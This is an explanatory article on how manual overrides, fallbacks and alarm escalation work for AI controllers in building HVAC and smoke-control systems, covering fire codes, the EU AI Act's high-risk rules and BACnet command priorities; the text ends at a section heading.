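# Manual override and alarm escalation in buildings controlled by AI

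## Where an AI controller sits in a building

In large buildings, heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems run automatically. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers compare the readings with target values and adjust valves, dampers, pumps and fans to close the gap. For most of this technology's history, engineers wrote the rules that set the targets. Since the late 2010s, some owners have handed part of that job to software that learns from the building's data or uses a model of the building to plan ahead. In some buildings, the software's choices are sent to the equipment without a person approving each one.

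Energy is the main reason to use AI controllers in buildings. HVAC accounts for roughly 38% of building energy use worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), though the share varies widely with climate and building type. The review lists operators' inability to interpret or override opaque controllers among the main barriers to wider use.

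Software that changes a cooling plant's settings every few minutes will sometimes be wrong, including when nobody is at the desk. A manual override is a person's command that takes precedence over the automatic one until the person releases it or it expires. Alarm escalation passes a warning along an ordered list of people and automatic actions until somebody responds. How well either works depends on what is above and below the AI in the control hierarchy.

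### From the machine upwards

*Control Challenges and Opportunities in Building Automation* (Bortoff, Eisenhower and colleagues, 2023) divides the building control hierarchy into three layers. It calls the division somewhat arbitrary because factory-built equipment increasingly does work that used to belong to higher layers.

The machines are at the lowest level. A chiller, the refrigeration machine that makes cold water for a large building's air conditioning, comes from the factory with its own controls, including cut-outs that stop the machine before it damages itself. The manual for one Trane chiller describes two protections against low temperatures. As the refrigerant nears its low-temperature limit, the chiller runs up to the limit without shutting down and delivers as much cold water as it can, even if that misses the setpoint (the target temperature). If the water in the evaporator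 comes close to freezing, the chiller shuts down at once. The software above is not meant to change such thresholds. On chillers that cool brine, YORK's *Safety shutdown messages* reserves changes to the low-pressure threshold for qualified service technicians, and on those that cool plain water, the value is fixed for each refrigerant.

The machine meets a setpoint from above only within its own limits. A cut-out protects the chiller, but when it trips, the people upstairs get warm air. The margins can also shrink by accident. Trane's *Low Evaporator Temperature Unit Off RTAC RTHD*, a support page, advises setting the cut-out 5°F below the lowest allowable chilled-water setpoint. With a lowest setpoint of 40°F (4.4°C), the cut-out is at 35°F, three degrees above freezing. Letting an AI controller use a lower setpoint later reduces that margin.

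Local controllers come next. The simplest is the wall thermostat, which switches heating or cooling on or off according to the gap between the measured temperature and the setpoint. In a large office, local controllers respond to each other's effects without needing commands from operators or higher-level software, whether in the building or in the cloud. When a room warms up, its controller opens a damper to let in more cool air, the pressure in the duct falls, and a second controller speeds up the supply fan to restore it.

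The sequence of operations coordinates whole systems through fixed rules that set when each chiller, pump and cooling tower starts and what setpoint it gets. The building management system (BMS), the network of computers and controllers that runs the plant, carries out this sequence. It also keeps the occupancy schedules, collects data, and exchanges information with lighting, security and fire systems.

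The AI controller usually sits above the existing controls, though it doesn't have to. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places where reinforcement learning (software that uses a numerical score to improve its decisions) can attach to the control stack. It can tune an existing local loop, replace that loop, work with a predictive model, or send setpoints and schedules to the loops below. The choice matters a good deal for override. If a supervisory AI controller stops sending commands, the loops beneath it still run and the old sequence can take over. If the AI has replaced a local loop, switching it off leaves that equipment without automatic control unless someone kept the old controller ready.

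### One five-minute cycle in a chiller plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisory controller in unusual detail. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran it in live experiments at two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each site had several chillers. One loop carries chilled water from the chillers to the building, and a second carries heat from the chillers to cooling towers.

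By default, the sequence of operations controls the plant. The plant accepts the AI's commands only after a BMS operator flips a switch. From then on, the following happens every five minutes.

The controller reads 50 measurements that the engineers selected from the 176 available. If a sensor misses a reading, the software can fill a short gap with a recent value. It then has one minute to produce an answer, because older data would no longer describe the plant.

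Each answer consists of twelve commands. At one site, these included a water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F), the number of pumps and towers to run, and the flow of condenser water (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute). The software generates about 100,000 combinations that respect the fixed limits on commands. For each combination, ten neural networks trained on the plant's records predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the future values of 24 readings that must stay within limits.

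The ten networks disagree to some degree, and the controller treats disagreement as a reason for caution. For a reading with an upper limit *u*, it keeps a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and α a weight, which the team set to 1. Take a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.4°F. With a spread of 0.3 the sum is 44.7 and the combination survives. With a spread of 0.9 it is 45.3, and the controller discards it.

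The controller normally picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In about one cycle in twenty, it instead favours combinations on which the networks disagree, to gather informative data. Operators will therefore occasionally see an odd setpoint that is intentional.

The engineers wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run, which kept that decision largely outside this procedure. They did so because the chillers had to avoid switching on and off more than once every two hours, and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

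The commands then go to the BMS, which runs its own safety checks and can modify a command before passing it to the valves, pumps and compressors. Their energy use over the next five minutes becomes the score for the decision, and the day's data goes into the next training run.

The software can check a limit on a command before sending it, so that limit is certain to hold. Such limits form a safety envelope if the learning part of the system cannot change them. A limit on a future reading, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, holds only if the prediction is right, and Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the design as tuning the targets of a trusted controller, and the evidence as two field experiments, well short of a broad and lasting rollout.

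### One bad sensor and three safeguards

An AI controller can learn to compensate for sensor drift. At Luo and colleagues' plant, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The building's limit of 45°F applied to the pipe sensor, but a chiller set to 45°F produced a reading of 43°F there. The AI controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F and saved energy without breaking the limit.

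That was a good result, assuming the pipe sensor was the accurate one. If the pipe sensor instead reads 2°F low, the water is really at 47°F, which is warmer than the building's manager allows, yet every number available to the controller looks fine. It can be impossible to tell from the data alone whether the controller has learned to correct an error or to make one.

If the pipe sensor's reading jumps to an absurd value or crosses a limit, software can detect the problem and trigger automatic fallback, which returns the plant to the sequence of operations, or to another preset state, without waiting for a person. In the live experiments that Luo and colleagues describe, fallback took over when the AI controller exceeded a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce any valid command. But if the sequence of operations uses the same pipe sensor, the fault will still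 affect the plant after fallback.

A sensor stuck at a believable 44°F is harder to catch because it breaks no limit, so nothing triggers the fallback. Someone has to notice that the rooms are warm or that two thermometers disagree, and then needs a manual override to act while the system reports no problem. That person might switch the AI off or fix a single chiller's setpoint by hand. Whether the manual setpoint takes effect depends on its command priority, which is how the BMS ranks competing commands. Luo and colleagues let both the AI team and the BMS provider disable the controller whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

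A manual override only helps if someone knows that something is wrong, and alarm escalation is meant to make sure someone does. A BMS might compare the two thermometers and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. The alarm does not move any valves, so if the technician on call does not respond within a set time, the escalation path sends the alarm to the next person or triggers an automatic action. Building contracts routinely cover the first step, which is alerting someone. For example, the State of Iowa's *Direct Digital Control System for HVAC* (2020), a contract specification, requires software that can alert mobile phones and pagers and can separate alarms by user, time schedule and equipment.

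People confuse these safeguards partly because all of them can end with the AI switched off, but a building can have one without the others. Luo and colleagues' automated checks caught many data faults during live control, but the team found some only by watching closely or by noticing that the plant had stopped using the AI. With a fallback but no alarm, the plant would have returned to its old rules without alerting anyone, and those sensors would have stayed broken.

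### Who may need to step in

Operators are the people, on site or remote, with authority to supervise and command the building's systems. They can see the plant's readings and reach most of its controls, and "override" usually means an override by an operator. But many buildings have nobody at the controls overnight.

Occupants, by contrast, feel a cold room before anyone reads about it on a screen, but they can adjust only the controls in that room. Damavandi and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which either the BMS or a person at the thermostat can adjust a room's radiator valve. Adjusting the valve may fix one room, but it won't fix a chiller with a bad sensor. In that case, the occupant can only report the discomfort and hope that the report reaches an operator.

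Firefighters work under time pressure in a building they may not know. They need the life-safety systems, which protect people in an emergency: fire alarms, smoke control, and the controls that give them command of the lifts. Losing smoke control for a few minutes can kill people, while losing comfort control for an hour only annoys them. Some buildings use the same equipment for both. For example, a fan that normally supplies fresh air may have to stop or extract smoke during a fire. The emergency command must then take priority over both the AI's command and any override an operator has left in place.

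Information also crosses this boundary. In its product announcements at Accelerate 2026, Honeywell Technologies (2026) lists its fire and life-safety range separately from its AI platform for building operators. That range includes an application that gives emergency responders live data from the connected building. Showing a fire crew the state of the building is a much smaller step than letting comfort software command a smoke fan, and the two should be assessed separately.

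### On sale and in pilot in late 2026

AI controllers for the supervisory position are now sold commercially. In September 2026 Trane announced AI Control for Water Systems, which the company says continuously learns and "helps adjust chiller plant setpoints". That wording leaves open whether a person approves each change. Trane's parent company, Trane Technologies, bought the Montréal firm BrainBox AI at the start of 2025, and BetaKit reported in May 2026 that the two had a network of more than 68,000 buildings. That figure counts connected buildings, whether or not AI acts in them without human approval. BrainBox's founder said he envisions agents that adjust temperatures without human intervention. A newer predictive controller from the same group, which recomputes its plan at every control cycle, was still exploratory in August 2026, when Trane Technologies named field trials as the next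 step.

Agents built on language models are also now offered for building control. In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies (2026) introduced Forge Cognition, whose agents run on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The company says the agents can interpret equipment data and coordinate actions across connected systems. It also says customers can choose manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous operation, and operators can override the platform at any time. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists the pilot sites, including NVIDIA's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University.

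Published research gives much less support for using such agents as controllers. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in HVAC operations, published between 2023 and March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers rated none of the studies as ready for industry to adopt now, three as near-term and 63 as research only. They favour language models for advice, document search and cleaning up data point names. Their review closed before Forge Cognition appeared, so it cannot show how well that product works, and the claim of autonomous operation currently rests on the vendor's word.

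True Alarm, one of the agents in Honeywell's Forge Cognition, classifies alarms from the building management system and uses operators' feedback to improve, with the aim of reducing false positives. Operators get too many alarms, and a good filter would help them. But the filter is also part of the escalation path. If it marks the bad-sensor alarm as a false positive, the operator may never learn that there was anything to override.

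## What laws, codes and standards require

Building rules required manual overrides long before AI controlled cooling plants. The strictest rules apply to smoke control systems, the fans and dampers that keep escape routes breathable during a fire. In the United States, these rules start as model codes, which become binding only when a state or city adopts them, often with amendments. The main model code is the International Building Code, which covers smoke control in section 909.

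### Who outranks whom in a fire

The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, in a version current to September 2024, requires a panel, for the fire department's emergency use only, that lets firefighters control mechanical smoke-control systems by hand or override their automatic control. In high-rises, the panel must be in the fire command centre. The rule makes no exception for any kind of automatic control, so it would also cover an AI controller that ran the smoke fans.

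Section 909 of the International Fire Code does not help an operator who wants to stop an AI controller from overcooling an office. Bellevue, Washington, limits the section to smoke-control systems that other parts of the code require. The City of Bellevue's *International Fire Code Section 909.1 amended* gives their purpose as keeping conditions survivable while occupants leave or move elsewhere in the building. It expressly excludes protecting the contents and returning the building to service quickly.

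The standards also rank commands so that no other command can cancel what a firefighter has just done at the panel. One manufacturer's manual, available on ManualsLib as *System Design Parameters*, explains the ranking under NFPA 92A, a National Fire Protection Association standard that the association later merged into NFPA 92. A manual command from the firefighters' panel takes precedence over the automatic smoke-control program. When that program first activates, it may override existing manual commands from any other operator terminal. It must override all ordinary HVAC programs, which rank lowest, and an AI controller that manages comfort belongs with them.

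Suppose an operator forces a supply fan to run because the AI keeps switching it off. Two hours later, a smoke detector triggers the smoke-control program, which stops the fan despite the operator's override. A firefighter can then restart the fan from the panel, and the program cannot stop it again. If the BMS ranked every human command above every automatic one, the operator's forgotten override would keep feeding air to the fire.

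The firefighters' smoke control panel must override all other controls except those that guard against electrical overload, provide for personal safety or prevent major damage to the system, according to ManualsLib's *Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, another part of the same manual. A second manufacturer's manual on ManualsLib recommends giving the panel the highest priority over smoke-control equipment, so that it also bypasses the hand switches elsewhere in the building. Both are suppliers' accounts of the requirements, so a designer still has to check the edition of the code that the local authority enforces.

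The City of Bellevue also requires smoke control to start immediately after an automatic or manual command, with the fans and dampers moving in an order that doesn't damage them. A building would break this rule if the command had to wait for the next five-minute cycle of a controller like the one Luo and colleagues describe, so the command needs to reach the fans and dampers without going through the AI.

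Sacramento's city code, in American Legal Publishing's *Fan override controls*, requires a separate three-position switch in the fire control room for each supply and return fan of a smoke-removal system. Firefighters must be able to move a switch out of automatic and back again without resetting any part of the life-safety system. Otherwise, a crew that ran a fan manually might have to restart other safety equipment during a fire before returning the fan to automatic control.

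The model code also requires tests where a fire alarm works together with smoke control. The International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*, from the 2018 edition, calls for testing the combined systems before the building can open, and then at intervals of up to ten years unless the building's test plan sets a different one. After failed equipment is repaired or replaced, testers need to retest only the functions it starts. Ten years may be reasonable for dampers and wiring, but an AI controller that shares a fan with the smoke-control system could go through hundreds of software versions in that time.

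### The occupant's thermostat

California's energy code has a comfort override rule for demand response, in which buildings reduce their electricity use when a utility sends a signal at times of high prices or strained supply. A participating thermostat might raise its cooling setpoint by a few degrees for an afternoon. Like an AI controller, the utility's signal changes the temperature in a room without anyone first asking the occupant.

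The technical rules for these thermostats are in Energy Code Ace's *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats*, a copy of an appendix to the state code. The thermostat must let the occupant, or the occupant's representative, change or eliminate its default response to the signals. It must also let the occupant override any single event and choose any setpoint at any time, including during an event. When the event ends, the thermostat returns to normal operation.

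Energy Code Ace's *Section 110.12*, from the 2022 edition of the code, requires demand-responsive controls to keep performing all their other functions when communications fail. For example, a thermostat that loses contact with the utility must still control the room's heating and cooling. The 2025 edition, as Energy Code Ace reproduces it, requires some electrical sockets to switch off in response to a signal, except in spaces where a health or life-safety law forbids controlling them automatically.

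These requirements apply to fewer products than their wording suggests. Energy Code Ace's *Other Requirements for DR Controls* explains that manufacturers have to certify that their thermostats comply. But according to the California Energy Commission, the requirements apply only where a building relies on the controls to comply with the energy code. Someone who installs a demand-response thermostat without needing it for compliance can choose one that doesn't meet the specification. For homes, the code requires such controls only as a condition of certain exceptions to other rules.

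The override clause would still be a good starting point for AI comfort control, because the occupant's right doesn't depend on why the temperature changed. The clause guarantees that the occupant can choose a setpoint, but it sets no minimum time for which that choice must last. An AI controller could replace the occupant's setpoint every five minutes and still comply, as long as the occupant could override it again. A useful rule for AI would need to state when the occupant's command expires and who may cancel it.

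### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

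In a building, the AI vendor would normally be the provider, the Act's word for the developer, and the owner or the facilities company would be the deployer. The two articles depend on each other, because a night technician can use a stop button only if the vendor has built one and the technician is allowed to press it.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover a building controller outside that class, however much of the plant it runs. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 and reports that the EU's 2026 amendments left the core requirements unchanged.

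The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act, or a safety component of such a product, provided that the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which include, under point 2, safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

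The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in Annex I products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not count on another delay.

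A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the European Parliament described the rest as still under development. Vendors therefore still have no recognised technical standard for what counts as an adequate override under Article 14.

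Many controllers now going into buildings may never come under these duties. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for Annex III systems that public authorities already use. A controller that retrains on the plant's data every night changes its behaviour constantly while its design stays much the same, and it's hard to say when such gradual change would count as significant.

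### Testing three systems against the guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 to help companies and regulators apply the high-risk test. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, still called them a draft. Even the final version will not be binding. The opening part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. The results below are therefore interpretations of a draft, and a court could reach different ones.

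A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve each command, because the European Commission looks at the provider's intended purpose for the system, which human involvement does not change. But when assessors decide whether AI is a safety component of critical infrastructure, the Commission wants them to consider whether a redundant system would protect the infrastructure and prevent the harm anyway. An AI controller backed by independent cut-outs is therefore more likely to escape the duty to provide a human override than one without them. This is defensible because the cut-outs limit the damage, but they won't help with a fault that doesn't trip them, such as the plausible but wrong temperature reading in the chiller plant.

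Annex III does not cover an AI controller that adjusts chiller setpoints in an office block to save energy. The European Commission excludes AI that optimises efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure from physical harm. Point 2 covers district heating and district cooling, but not an office cooling its own rooms. Under the draft, a national government must also have identified the organisation using the AI as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience, which is unlikely for an ordinary landlord.

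The draft counts the provision of data centre services as critical digital infrastructure, so a large data centre operator could meet the conditions on sector and status. Its cooling optimiser would probably still not be covered, because the software's purpose is efficiency. That could change if the operator also relied on the same software to detect dangerous overheating and shut equipment down, which would give it a protective function.

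The product-safety route is harder to apply. It draws on laws covering machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and gas-burning appliances, among other products. The European Commission considers AI a safety component of such a product if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An energy optimiser doesn't meet the first test. The Commission illustrates the second with two household systems. AI that plans heating schedules around a family's habits is not a safety component if a failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. AI that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if the product's design means that a failure could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire.

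An office chiller controller is normally like the heating schedule. If it picks a bad setpoint, the rooms get warm, but the chiller's own cut-outs still protect the machine. It becomes more like the gas appliance if someone lets it change the cut-outs, because water could then freeze in the evaporator and wreck the chiller, and the draft takes damage to property into account. The use of the building might also matter, because warm rooms that would only annoy office workers can make people in a care home ill during a heatwave, and the draft counts illness as harm to health. In both cases, the AI would be high-risk only if the product also needed an independent conformity assessment.

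A district-heating controller is more likely to meet the Annex III test, because the draft names district heating. If the network's operator is a designated critical entity, an AI that only chooses supply temperatures and pump speeds to save fuel is an optimiser and does not meet the test. It is high-risk if it also detects dangerous pressure and triggers a safe stop, because that is one of the safety functions on the Commission's list. The same software would not meet the test at a smaller operator without the designation, as McCann FitzGerald points out for critical infrastructure in general.

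An optimiser that leaves a district without heat in January while every pipe and pump stays intact is hard to classify. The Act's recital on critical infrastructure says these systems are regulated because they can endanger life and health on a large scale, and a long winter outage fits that description. But the European Commission's draft bases the test on the physical integrity of the infrastructure and limits it to AI that performs a protective function. It leaves out the second ground in the product rules, failure that endangers people, even though the Act uses one definition of a safety component for both products and infrastructure. On that reading, the optimiser is not a safety component. This looks like a gap in the draft, which the final version or a court could close by applying the whole definition.

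It is also unclear when alarm software counts as high-risk. The draft treats AI that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. It excludes other anomaly detectors from the high-risk category, including one that warns the control centre of a likely outage and leaves the operator to act. The Commission reasons that the warning is only one precaution among several and that a false warning causes no outage. That reasoning addresses false alarms, but not missed alarms if the operators have come to rely on the software to tell them when to look. The same concern would arise with an AI filter that sorted the alarms of a district-heating network.

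An AI smoke-control function has a safety purpose, but in an office it may fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example of a high-risk system, because it directly protects people and the building. But that example depends on the sector and on the operator's designation as a critical entity, and an office block normally meets neither condition. The function may not qualify as high-risk under the product rules either, because the draft's list of covered products does not mention construction products, the category of EU law to which smoke dampers and smoke fans usually belong. AI that controlled a lift during a fire would more clearly qualify, because lifts are on the list.

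The AI Act's override duties could therefore apply to smoke-control software in a data centre but not to the same software in the office tower next door, where far more people might need to escape. National fire rules would still apply to the tower. For the systems most likely to kill someone if an override fails, safety depends more on those older rules than on the AI Act.

### A proposal to inspect AI in New York's buildings

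New York City does not require inspections of the AI software that controls private buildings, according to *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems*, an opinion article in the Commercial Observer. Its author, Mary Michaels, is a master's student in global security at New York University who previously worked for a construction company. She proposes regulating such software as building equipment. The Department of Buildings would review the plans and issue a permit for any AI that controls access, safety or core building functions. The software would then undergo an independent review before anyone moved in, and further tests every year or two.

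The review before occupancy would cover lifts, HVAC, smoke control, door access and on-site energy. Reviewers would test what happens when the cloud connection fails, a sensor gives false readings or the AI misclassifies a situation. They would also check that the life-safety network is separate from the networks for tenants and the building's office systems. At each retest, inspectors would compare the live system with its documented purpose, review the version history and check a sample of logged decisions for signs of drift. Michaels also wants human approval for higher-risk actions, but none of these proposals is law.

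Her best argument is that a building's controls can change after inspection. City inspectors approve pipes, wiring and steel that stay much the same for years, but a vendor can change an alarm threshold or reduce a fan's speed through a remote update months after the building opens, and city inspectors would not notice. The ten-year interval in the model code supports her, because if the only test of the whole fire response took place before the update, a pass is weak evidence of how the building would respond now.

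Michaels's evidence for the danger is thinner. She writes that AI-driven systems control when smoke fans speed up in a crisis, but names no building where they do. Her one incident is a ransomware attack in September 2023 on Johnson Controls, a large supplier of building controls, which disrupted the company's own IT systems. The attack is a good reason to worry about depending on a vendor, but it didn't involve an AI controller making a bad decision or an override failing.

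The new duties also face reasonable objections. Fire codes already require the firefighters' panel to take priority over automatic control, whatever software provides it. If a comfort controller does rank last in the order of command, an extra inspection of its logic adds little protection in a fire. The proposal also covers biometric door locks and software that scores prospective tenants, which present quite different problems and would need inspectors with different skills. The Commission set a much narrower scope, partly to avoid burdening low-risk products.

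An annual inspection would also have a milder form of the fault that Michaels finds in the current system, because a vendor could pass in March and change the software in April. Owners who feared a failed retest might put off updates, including security fixes. A narrower rule would require an independent check of smoke control, emergency door release or alarm thresholds before any update that can affect them goes live. Michaels suggests a similar rule for biometric access and tenant scoring, with audits after major updates, but it would make more sense for smoke control.

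A rule like that would still only create a duty. The Massachusetts regulation can require a panel in every high-rise fire command centre, but it can't show how many of those panels would operate the right damper. Article 14, which no building operator has yet had to obey, has the same limit. Test results and incident records are needed to establish whether overrides work.

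## How manual override and automatic fallback work

A fan can run at only one speed at a time, but several people and programs may send it commands. OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician all commanding the same equipment. An AI controller adds another source of commands. BACnet, a communication standard that many building controllers use, resolves these conflicts by ranking the commands. The rank an installer gives the AI's commands largely determines whether a person can overrule them.

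### Sixteen slots for one fan

ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that maintains BACnet, reprinted the ranking rule in its answer to a technical question about the standard's 2024 edition. Each point that takes ranked commands, such as a fan's speed, has a priority array of 16 slots, ranked from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest). The device stores each command's value in the slot the sender specifies, or in slot 16 if the sender doesn't specify one. It then uses the value in the highest-ranking slot that isn't empty. To release a command, the sender writes Null, which means "no command", into the same slot.

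*Command prioritization*, a manual page from the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, lists the usual meanings of the priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands and level 2 for automatic ones, which matches the order of command in a fire. Level 5 protects critical equipment, level 6 enforces minimum running and resting times, and level 8 is for the operator's commands. Because level 6 outranks level 8, an operator who stops a compressor from the screen may have to wait until its minimum running time is over. If all 16 levels are empty, the device uses a preset default.

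Suppose an office's supply fan has a schedule at level 16 and an AI controller at level 10. Blank cells are empty slots.

| Time | Event | Level 2: smoke program | Level 8: operator | Level 10: AI | Level 16: schedule | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Schedule writes 40% | | | | 40% | 40% |
| 08:05 | AI writes 60% | | | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 10:00 | Operator writes 100% | | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
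| 11:00 | Operator releases the fan | | | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 14:00 | AI's connection drops | | | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 18:00 | Schedule writes 20% for the evening | | | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 19:00 | Smoke program writes 0% | 0% | | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 20:00 | Smoke program releases the fan after a reset | | | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The override works at 10:00, but it doesn't delete the lower-priority commands. When the operator releases the override, the fan immediately follows whatever command is in the AI's slot at that moment.

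After 14:00 the fan runs on the last command from a program that no longer receives data from the building, and the evening schedule has no effect. Schneider Electric's *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) describes the same fault in ordinary software. A schedule can't change a point that another process commands at a higher priority until someone releases that command. The smoke program does stop the fan, because level 2 outranks both the last command and the schedule, but an hour later the fan restarts on a command that is six hours old.

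The operator may not be able to tell from a confirmation message whether a command has taken effect. Verush (2026), in *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, reports that a test controller confirmed a command at level 8 while a level 2 command was in force. The screen needs to show which level is in control and the fan's measured speed.

### When the AI shares the operator's level

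Each slot stores only one value. If the AI also writes at level 8, the operator's 100% lasts only until the AI's next cycle overwrites it, which takes at most five minutes with a controller like the one Luo and colleagues describe. If the AI releases its command during a normal shutdown by writing Null to level 8, it also deletes any value the operator had put there.

Software and manual commands can end up sharing a priority level if an installer leaves a default setting unchanged. VOLTTRON is an open-source platform for building-control software, and its *BACnet Driver* documentation describes a setting for the highest priority at which software may write. The default is level 8. The sample configuration sets the limit to level 10, a lower priority, and the driver then rejects any write above that limit. Siemens' *Lighting Control* also lists both the operator's manual commands and a scheduler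 program at level 8.

In BACnet, the sender of a command chooses its priority, so the limit on the AI's priority should be in a component that the AI can't reconfigure. Siemens already restricts people this way, letting users command or release only the levels that their privileges allow, according to its *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*. *Quiver* (2016) reports that facilities managers at one university gave researchers a single fixed level for their control experiments, which the researchers had to release afterwards so that normal control could resume. An AI vendor could work under the same terms.

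Some points have no priority array. ASHRAE's 2025 ruling covers stored values, a type of point that may or may not support ranking. If a point doesn't support ranking, the device ignores the priority number, so the AI's next write can overwrite an operator's setpoint. If the operator then tries to release the point, the device can report success without changing anything. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, an article from a supplier of BACnet tools, explains that the manufacturer decides which values support ranking, and that the presence of an array suggests but doesn't prove that a value does. The installer therefore has to test each point the AI will write to.

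### Clearing a command after the connection fails

BACnet's clause on ranking commands sets no time limit on them. That suits a schedule that sends commands twice a day, but an AI command can be out of date within minutes. *Privacy-aware Fully Model-Free Event-triggered Cloud-based HVAC Control* (2024) simulated what happens when a cloud controller and an HVAC system communicate less often. When the communication rate fell below about 36%, temperature violations rose rapidly because the system was running on commands based on old data, and a broken connection would reduce that rate to zero.

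Communication faults are also a realistic worry in working buildings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial testbed, where failures often came from operational problems such as communication errors rather than from the control algorithms.

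A heartbeat timer limits how long an old command can last. The AI's software regularly changes a value in a building controller, and each change restarts a countdown there. If the countdown runs out, the controller writes Null to the AI's slot. With a three-minute countdown, the fan in the table would fall to the schedule's 40% at about 14:03, then to its 20% at 18:00.

VOLTTRON's *Heartbeat Signal* describes a pulse that alternates between 1 and 0. A constant 1 would look the same whether the software was running or had stopped. The timer that detects a missing pulse has to be on the building's side of the connection, because a disconnected program can't withdraw its commands. VOLTTRON sends the pulse, but someone still has to set up the device to respond when it stops. Building Controls Group's *BASstat temperature configuration via BACnet* describes a thermostat with that response built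 in. A supervisor can supply the thermostat with a temperature from elsewhere, but if the pulse stops, the thermostat returns to its own sensor and default settings.

The countdown must be long enough that a brief network fault doesn't trigger the fallback. *Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (2024), on industrial controllers, recommends allowing for such faults when setting both the interval between heartbeats and the permitted number of missed ones. A comfort controller in an office can use a long countdown, because running a fan at an outdated speed for ten minutes does little harm. A machine in which water could freeze in that time needs its own cut-out, however long the countdown is.

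Designers also have to decide what happens when the heartbeat returns. The BASstat thermostat resumes at the next pulse, so on a poor connection it could keep switching back and forth. *TALOS (Total Automation of LabVIEW Operations for Science)* (2024) describes a control framework for physics experiments that puts the whole system into an idle safe mode when certain messages stop, and only a person can end that mode. A building shouldn't go idle, because people still need air, but it could stay on the sequence of operations until someone restores the AI. This would lose some energy savings.

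A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is still running. VOLTTRON's heartbeat comes from the platform, so it could continue after the AI program on that platform had crashed. A better design would send a heartbeat only after the AI has produced a valid new decision.

The BMS can also check the age of a command directly. ASHRAE (2020) describes a BACnet property that records when each slot was last written to, and ASHRAE has ruled that slots filled at start-up must carry a valid source and time. On equipment with these records, the BMS could clear any AI command older than, say, 15 minutes.

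Rewriting values at regular intervals, a common remedy for outages, could defeat that check. Schneider Electric's *Is there a setting that will retransmit a BACnet point* recommends it because devices can come back from an outage with default values. But if a supervisory station between the AI and the fan keeps rewriting the AI's last value, the timestamp stays recent even after the AI stops sending values.

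A restart can also delete the operator's command. Chipkin describes arrays whose slots are all empty after a restart. A short power cut could therefore remove an override, and the AI would fill its own slot again at the next cycle. It would help if the station rewrote the operator's command after a restart, as long as it didn't also rewrite the AI's.

### Switches at the machine and for the whole plant

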